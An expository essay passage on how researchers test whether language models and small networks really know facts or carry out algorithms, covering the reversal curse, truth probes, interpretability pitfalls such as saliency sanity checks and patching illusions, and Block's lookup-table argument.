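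The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing direction too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once normally and once backward with names kept intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. Ma and colleagues made a milder change, adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which don't indicate who is married to whom. This raised the score of a model with a billion weights on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. They also proved that, with these sentences added, the simplest weights that fit the training set in the simplified transformer also link Bob back to Alice.

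Another remedy is to train the model to restore words hidden anywhere in a sentence, so that it sometimes has to recover a name from the description after it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models trained this way. On invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% in the reverse direction and a version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 45.0%. Both fell to zero when the researchers never hid the names.

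Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that these models have a single representation of each fact that works in both directions. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models seem to have learned two separate entries for each fact, like a phone book with a second list sorted by number, though the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

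A model with two entries can still answer both questions, so this finding is no reason to deny that it knows the answers. But its answers could become inconsistent if someone corrects one entry and the other keeps the old information.

### From Dallas to Austin

Knowing facts also involves combining them. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities, which texts often mention together.

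Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the new answers, and the model must have used the state to find the capital. But the researchers also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step path, so the original answer came from both.

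In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured how often models chain facts in this way, which a single prompt cannot show. They took pairs of facts that a model could state separately and asked questions that required both, without letting the model write down the intermediate answer. They also excluded questions that a model could probably answer by association. When the intermediate answer was a country, the best models succeeded about 80% of the time. When it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actress was born, they succeeded only about 5% of the time.

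One possible reason for such failures is that the second lookup can't begin until the first has produced its result, and by then the forward pass may have too few layers left. Writing down the intermediate answer avoids this problem, as it does in long sums. The Dallas result supports the claim that Haiku can combine these two facts, but it doesn't show that a model can silently combine any two facts it can state.

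### Does the model represent the fact as true?

Philosophers usually hold that knowing something involves believing it. A model could associate the Space Needle with Seattle without believing that the Space Needle is there. Several teams have therefore trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, it may have detected something like the model's beliefs.

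Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). A probe that detects truth should reverse its output when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Paris is not the capital of France", but these probes did not do so reliably. They had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, such as how well the words fit together, and "Paris" and "capital of France" fit together with or without the "not". The horse classifier had relied on the photographer's tag in a similar way.

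The failure weakens the claim that these probes had found beliefs, but it does not show that the models have none. The researchers may have looked for the wrong thing, as with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that several models have one direction that separates true from false statements in general, and another that separates them in opposite ways for plain and negated sentences. A probe trained only on plain sentences learns a mixture of the two directions, so it fails on negated sentences. Training on both kinds of sentence largely solved the problem.

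Even a probe that passes this test might read information that the model never uses. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right about things the model has had the chance to learn.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts should fit together, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true.
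- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects, from geography to medicine.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it to produce its output.

The probes that failed on negation did badly on coherence. The interventions on factual recall provide evidence that models use the vectors that supply an answer, but not that they use a general marker of truth. So far, there is better evidence that models store and use information about the world than that they believe it.

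In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of most leading theories, since the models' activations carry information, affect behavior and mirror the structure of what they represent. But beliefs also have to combine with goals to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that this happens in language models inconclusive. An interpretationist would instead ask whether attributing the belief helps make sense of what the model does.

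### No knowledge, one-way knowledge or poor access?

The reversal results leave three ways to describe a model that says Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't name Pfeiffer's son.

The case that a language model knows nothing about the facts it states, and has only learned which words follow which, is weak unless knowledge requires belief in a strict sense that models don't meet. The reversal curse seems to support that case, because people who understand the sentence about Tom Cruise's mother also understand that he is her son. But a model that had only memorized strings should fail when the wording changes, and GPT-3 answered questions about the invented people in wordings it had never seen. Edited facts also carry over to new wordings, and the features for Texas served as an intermediate step to another fact. Beckmann and Queloz count a learned link between internal features,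 such as one from Michael Jordan to basketball, as a modest form of understanding they call state-of-the-world understanding.

A second description is that the model knows the fact in only one direction. It can say who Daphne Barrington is, but not who directed "A Journey Through Time". This description best fits the experiments with invented people, where the reverse score was zero and the right name was no more likely than a random one. It narrows the claim that the model knows the fact without refuting it. It sounds odd because we normally identify a fact by its content, which is the same in both directions. It is safer to say that these models can answer a certain kind of question than that they know the fact.

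The third description is that the model has the fact but can't always recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, provide the best evidence for this in newer models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually got each of four other questions right, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33%.

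Reverse questions were harder for the models than direct ones, but not when the models could choose from four options. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. A tester who saw only the answers given without reasoning would have concluded that the models had never learned many of these facts.

A model could produce these results without having stored the facts in both directions. Suppose it has learned only that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If it is asked which band first played there, and Oasis is one of the options, it can recall where each band played its first gig and pick the one that matches. A model that reasons before answering can do the same with bands it comes up with itself. One-way storage and poor access can therefore describe the same model, just as a phone book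 contains the name that goes with a number, but finding it takes a search through the entries. Some of the facts may also have appeared in both orders in the training text, which would also make the reverse questions easier.

People search this way too. Many people asked which letter comes before Q will recite from an earlier letter until they reach it. Reciting the whole alphabet backward is slower still, and Berglund and colleagues note that psychologists have often found backward recall harder than forward. We still say these people know the alphabet. By the same standard, a model that can find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son after some reasoning knows who he is, even if its first answer was wrong.

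The comparison with the alphabet is limited because people learn the alphabet by reciting it in one direction, which is not how they learn most facts about people and places. A model's memory is better compared with a person's memory of a fact learned months ago than with the ability to reverse a sentence just read. Someone who has just read a sentence is more like a model with the sentence in its prompt, and such a model can usually reverse it too. A language student may recognize a foreign word immediately but be unable to produce it from its translation. Even then, the student will often find the right word more familiar than a random one, whereas GPT-3 showed no such preference for the correct names of the invented people. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in humans as stark as this.

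## When can a claim about a network's mechanism be trusted?

A finding about a network's internals can undermine the claim that the network has a certain competence only if the finding is correct. Attribution maps, probes and interventions have all produced convincing results that other researchers later overturned or disputed. Even when every measurement is sound, more than one mechanism may fit the data.

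### Maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and made a new map of the same picture each time. A map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal.

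Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces similar pictures. The maps had looked convincing because they showed the object's outline, which came from the input image.

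Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Other methods gave mixed results. When the researchers multiplied each pixel by its gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after randomization, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation exposed the horse classifier's reliance on the photographer's tag, but in some networks a basic version of the method is equivalent to multiplying pixels by gradients. Its pixel map would therefore have been weak evidence without the experiments that removed and added the tag.

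Passing the randomization test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it highlights the right pixels. The result can also vary between networks, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) recommends testing each combination of network and method. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own maps.

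### Probes that learn meaningless labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether probes reveal what a network represents or just learn the task themselves. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. They also trained the same probes on a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category, so "cat" might always be labeled an adverb. Because the categories are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label.

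Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on real categories | Accuracy on random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicted nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, can also change a conclusion about where a network represents something. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that words are easier to identify there.

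Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are trivial and unlike real language, since a simple list of words and labels solves them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for judging probes.

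Li and colleagues used a different check, keeping the labels the same but comparing the trained Othello network with an untrained one. Neither check shows that the network uses the information, and the last-layer chess probes didn't show this either.

### Interventions that open a dormant path

Interventions are meant to show that a network uses particular information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that an edit can change the output as predicted by opening a path that the network doesn't normally use. They studied subspace patching, in which researchers run a network on one input but replace its activations along one chosen direction with those from another input.

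Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output, because its outgoing weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third does the copying.

If we now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch turns on the second unit because the first unit differs between the two runs. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units, although the unpatched network uses the third.

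Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John". The circuit uses a signal about which name came first. To find directions that carry this signal, they searched automatically for ones where patching between sentences with the names in opposite orders would make the model favor the wrong name. They searched both a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant and the main vector that passes from layer to layer.

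| What the researchers patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the main vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

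A loss of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a negative loss means it prefers the right name more strongly. The direction in the block had a large effect even though replacing the whole block had almost none, which is a warning sign. Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and checking whether the patch still works. The patch mostly stopped working in the block but not in the main vector. They also argue that dormant paths explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

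In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which several of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and say that these effects are facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the toy network's third unit fails the proposed check, even though both sides agree that this unit does the copying. When they removed the disconnected part of the unit's direction and patched along the rest, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5.

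Their calculation uses a shortened vector, but Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling to that length gives 5, so the third unit passes the check. The misleading direction then passes too, because removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same vector, so the check doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since a different choice of coordinates would swap the directions' roles. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of independent directions in the block can affect the output.

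Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider a direction that switches only 4.2% of predictions a failed search, not a deceptive success. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of the model contribute to this signal, so it matters that changing one part removes half the preference. On factual recall, Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it may just make the model return one particular answer.

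The two teams largely agree about where the signal is. The reply's search also found it in the main vector, with a success rate of about 70%, and hardly at all in the neurons. The teams disagree mainly about what to call a direction that works only when researchers patch it. Whatever they call it, an edit found by searching for a large effect is weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

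This doubt applies less to the edits to Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues found their directions with probes trained to read the board, not by searching for directions that changed the output. They also edited the main vector, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely.

### Two explanations for the same networks

Researchers can study a tiny network thoroughly and still misidentify its algorithm. The best-documented dispute is about networks that combine permutations, or reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five cards. Doing one reordering after another has the same result as some single reordering, and a network can learn the full table of 120 × 120 combinations. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition on a clock face is another example.

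Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn this table by multiplying matrices. Each shuffle g has a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
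3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

If the matrices are rotations, this is the Clock method for modular addition.

The evidence for the account looked strong. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores and almost all the variation in its input weights. Deleting the larger set's ρ(ab) component from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting what the account treated as noise did not hurt performance.

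In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts shuffles into a few classes, called cosets. One coset contains every shuffle that moves the card in position 1 to position 5.

A neuron can help test, without multiplying matrices, whether a combined shuffle belongs to this class. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from position 1 to position m, and the second moves the card from position n to position 5. Together they move the card from 1 to 5 exactly when m = n. The neuron assigns the positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts the value for n from the value for m. If m and n are both 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If m is 2 and n is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron fires, which shows that the combined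 shuffle is not in the class.

Neurons of this type output 0 for negative totals, so this one detects only half of the mismatches. Another neuron with the signs reversed detects the rest. The matches among the 25 pairs of starting and final positions determine the shuffle.

Stander and colleagues then tested this account's prediction that reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the comparison, while reversing both should not. Accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. They also replaced the neurons' activation function with the absolute value, so that each neuron would respond to mismatches in both directions. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell further, which the matrix account does not predict.

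Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence for matrix multiplication had looked so good. The network in effect counts the cosets that contain both the right answer and the candidate. They proved that this count correlates with the trace, so the scores would look much the same even if the network never multiplied matrices. They found no sign that it did, apart from a simple one-dimensional case.

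Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. With five cards, one set of matrices acts on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Shuffling the cards permutes these vectors, just as turning a triangle can swap its corners. Each neuron projects the vectors onto a line, giving a few distinct numbers. The matrices describe how the vectors move, and the cosets specify which vector ends up where, so each team had described part of the same structure.

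Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program checks the explanation instead of assuming it is correct, so a wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee. For 45% of the networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times as fast as trying every input. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. The other 55% of networks may work differently, or the calculation may be too cautious for them.

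Both accounts remain in use. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on the matrix algorithm, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes related networks learning one set of matrices at a time.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the multiplication table alone to predict, before training, which small part of the space of possible input representations a network would end up using. When they confined networks to that part from the start, the typical wait before the networks generalized fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. When they let through only whether each input shuffle was odd or even, 60 answers remained possible, so accuracy could not exceed 1 in 60. These results are strong evidence about what the networks have to represent, but they don't settle how the neurons combine the inputs.

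None of these teams doubted that the networks could combine shuffles. According to the first account, the networks did this by multiplying matrices, but the second account gave good reason to withdraw that claim.

### Several explanations that all fit

In the shuffling networks, experiments eventually separated the rival accounts. Sometimes no experiment on the available inputs can do this, a problem called non-identifiability. Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

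h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), y = h₁ + h₂.

On one reading, the first unit detects "a but not b", the second detects "b but not a", and the output means "one or the other". On another reading, the network calculates the distance between two numbers. Both readings fit every step on every permitted input.

The circuit can be ambiguous too. If the network also had exact copies of both units, and answered 1 whenever the total was above 0, it would still work with either the originals or the copies removed, so either pair could count as the circuit.

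Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched networks small enough to check exhaustively and found different circuits that reproduced the same behavior, as well as single circuits that allowed several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activations using interchange interventions, which swap an intermediate value from one run into another and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Several algorithms passed this test for the same network.

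Philosophers and researchers disagree about how to judge an account of a network's mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behavior, and that a faithful account must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there must be one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge an account by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

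The ambiguity matters for claims about what a network can do only when the rival accounts disagree about the ability. Both accounts of the two-input network imply that it can do its task. But if a language model adds according to one account and looks up stored sums according to another, and no test could show which is right, neither account could overturn the claim that the model can add.

### Does a rock run every program?

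Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually keep this map linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, such as different inputs producing different activations. They also fitted complicated maps to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task with two names, and got a perfect score on interchange interventions for that task. The maps had supplied the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

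Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, p₁ to p₄. If we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the rock has run the program. Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of this simple kind, so having a mind can't just be a matter of running the right program.

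Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program also determines what would have happened from other starting states or with other inputs, while Putnam's translation covers only what did happen. But Chalmers saw that requiring an object to match the program in those other cases was still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial could do so for simple programs. He therefore also required the program's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object and affecting the others in the right way.

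Interchange interventions test Chalmers's first requirement, since they check what the network would do if an intermediate value were different. Sutter and colleagues showed that passing this test isn't enough for networks either, if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can mix all the activations together. Restricting the map to simple forms solves the problem but may hide real structure, and researchers haven't agreed on how simple it must be. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights is a useful precaution. If that network matches the algorithm too, the original match is not evidence that the trained network runs it.

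### Grading a claim about a mechanism

An account that covers only part of a network can undercut an attribution but can rarely rebut it, because a working mechanism may exist elsewhere. From weakest to strongest, the evidence for a mechanism can be graded roughly as follows:

1. A map or probe finds the relevant information, and the same method fails on random weights or random labels.
2. An intervention changes the output as predicted. The map between activations and variables is simple, and the effect holds on inputs that researchers did not use to find it.
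3. The account states how much of the behavior it covers, and researchers have tested what the rest of the network contributes. Chughtai and colleagues did this and still missed part of the structure.
4. The account predicts a result that its rivals do not, as the coset account did for the absolute value.
5. The account predicts new failures before anyone has seen them, as the account of the circuit for "Mary" and "John" did.
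6. The account yields a proof of how well the network must perform. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues achieved a strong guarantee for fewer than half of their networks, each of which had a single hidden layer.

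## Would a lookup table with the same behavior have the competence?

Suppose researchers know for certain that a system is a lookup table, which only finds each input in a stored list and returns the output listed with it. If the list has a good answer to every question anyone could ask, asking the system questions will not reveal how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system would have the ability it appears to have.

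### Block's conversation machine

The best-known example comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The view was inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

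For a test that lasts an hour, Block's machine works like this:

1. Its makers list every series of sentences that two parties could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because typing speed is limited and so is the number of characters.
2. They keep only the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might write what a particular person, such as an Aunt Bertha, would say.
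3. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine stores a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it would pass every one-hour test. Its makers could prepare it for a longer test in the same way. But it only matches strings, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior.

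Block does not require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us although their minds work differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument requires only that at least one kind of processing, such as a simple search through a huge memory, is not enough for intelligence.

Critics might object to the fixed time limit, but Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. A critic could reply that people would keep going if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the machine would run out of entries. Block accepts this but points out that it is a claim about people's inner mechanisms, and a purely behavioral definition was supposed to avoid such claims.

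### Too big to exist

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts more carefully. He limits the judge to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and still gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. Over 50 turns, that makes about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ points at which the machine needs a reply. (McDermott gives the total as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.)

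Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were by definition the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent system with that capacity would refute the definition, even if it could exist only under different laws of physics. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence that way, but a poor one to someone who treats sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence in the actual world.

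Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, takes that second position. He grants that Block's machine is conceptually possible, but adds a limit on size. A system counts as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially, multiplying with each extra sentence of conversation. Block reports that Daniel Dennett had urged him to adopt a similar limit. Shieber does not consider the limit arbitrary, because it makes precise the requirement that the system has not memorized its replies.

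Block objects that a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already agreed with him. He is right about the definition, but a tester can check this condition from outside. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a memorizing machine could last. He assumes that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 200 words a minute, that is about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations lasting t seconds is about

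2^(16.7t).

A machine that filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than any known particle, could hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. Even if each conversation took up only one bit, the machine would run out of room after 610/16.7 seconds, or about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add less than a second. The limit falls to 27 seconds when Shieber accounts for the time signals need to cross the machine. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, the limit is under six seconds.

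A system that can converse sensibly on any subject for an hour is therefore not a table of whole conversations, and we can tell this without looking inside it. Shieber acknowledges that this doesn't prove the system intelligent, since a compact system might lack intelligence for some other reason. Block had suggested, for example, a computer that works out what you would say by simulating every particle in your body. It would need no extra storage to continue for another hour. Block called this machine and similar simulations of a person's brain or psychology "arguably" unintelligent, but he did not give a full argument. Shieber reports that Block later thought the claim about simulating a person's mind went too far.

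### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that the only intelligence his machine shows is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply in that conversation. A critic could object that any program's intelligence is only that of its programmers. Block answers that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its puns would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents did a lot to produce it.

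The table's origin can't be the reason it lacks intelligence, though, and Block agrees in a footnote. An identical machine that came into existence by cosmic accident would have no makers, but it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as elementary. Similarly, language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but that alone does not make everything they write an echo. A model echoes an author when it recites a memorized passage, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was not echoing anyone when it used its addition features to work out the year in a journal citation.

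McDermott denies that the table has to be unintelligent. He starts with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and assumes that it is intelligent. Programmers sometimes speed up code by unrolling a loop, for example by replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. Because the test lasts only an hour, someone could in principle unroll the whole program into a gigantic list of rules of the form "if the judge has typed this, type that". None of these changes would affect the program's replies. McDermott asks at which point the program would stop being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

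Small changes can add up, as they did with the variants of quicksort, so the program and the table can differ even without a clear boundary between them. Also, to fill in the table's replies, someone has to compute what the program would type in every possible conversation. Any thinking would happen during that computation, and the finished table would only play back the results. Still, McDermott's example shows that many systems lie between the program and the table, each storing a little more and computing a little less than the one before.

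### A hundred sentences or twenty words

Some lookup tables are small enough for a person to learn, so they can't all be dismissed as too big to exist. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences of the form "Anna sleeps." One speaker has learned all 100 sentences as a list, with a separate meaning for each. Another has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, so testing them on those sentences would not show which one had learned the list.

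The speakers would differ in how they learn and forget:

| What happens | Speaker who learned a list | Speaker who learned words |
|---|---|---|
| An injury destroys one stored item | Loses one sentence | Loses all ten sentences containing that word |
| The speaker learns what "Zoe sleeps" means, where "Zoe" is a new name | Gains one sentence | Gains ten sentences, one for each predicate |

Suppose an injury leaves a speaker unable to understand exactly ten sentences, all of which contain "Anna". If the speaker had lost ten entries at random from a list, the chance that all ten would share a word is about 1 in 870 billion. It is much more likely that the injury damaged a single internal state involved in understanding all ten.

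An observer could collect this evidence without examining anyone's brain, but only by watching the speakers change. With a network, researchers can cause such damage themselves. For example, when Nikankin and colleagues deleted the neurons for one arithmetic rule, accuracy usually fell most on the problems that the rule covered.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this kind of evidence to ask whether language models have tacit knowledge. The term comes from an account by the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a real cause of its behavior, even though the system doesn't contain an explicit statement of it. Davies sets three conditions:

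- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal cause is responsible for all of them. A single cause might produce every answer that depends on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that follow the pattern share an internal property that brings this cause into play.

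A network that had memorized the answer to each question separately would fail the condition of causal systematicity, because its answers would have no shared cause that could be changed to alter them all. Changing one stored answer would leave the others as they were.

Davies thought that networks like those of his time failed the condition of syntactic structure, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. For example, "coffee" produces slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that the representations only need to be similar enough to engage the same mechanism, and that language models meet this weaker condition.

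The main evidence for shared causes comes from Meng and colleagues' edits to a model's stored facts. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. If an edit can override other layers, as Hase and colleagues suggest, one edit might change ten answers at once even if several causes had originally produced them. The shared cause may also explain only part of the pattern, since Meng and colleagues' edits did not carry over to questions that reversed the fact. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in a stronger sense.

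### How much can a network memorize?

A network's size limits how much of its behavior could come from a table. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally machines like Block's. The models recite some of their training text, but they also produce new text, and they can memorize only a limited amount.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that limit by training models on random sequences. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the amount of data increased, the models memorized more, until the total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights.

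Measured storage capacity per parameter depends on the setup. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in models trained on each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test with random data on its own small transformers and found about 0.8.

Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could memorize

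25,000,000 × 3.6 = 90 million bits.

It trained on 20 million games of about 60 moves. Six bits are enough to pick out one of 60 squares, so a plain record of the games would take up

20,000,000 × 60 × 6 = 7.2 billion bits.

Storing the games would take 80 times the network's capacity, which comes to 4.5 bits per game, too few to record a single move. A code that numbered only the legal moves would take less space. With eight legal moves on each turn, it would need three bits per move, but the games would still take 40 times the network's capacity. Such a code would also be usable only by a system that could already work out which moves were legal.

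Othello-GPT is not a table of the games it trained on. Such a table would not explain its success, because a network whose training data left out all games with one of the four opening moves still made legal moves in games that started with that move.

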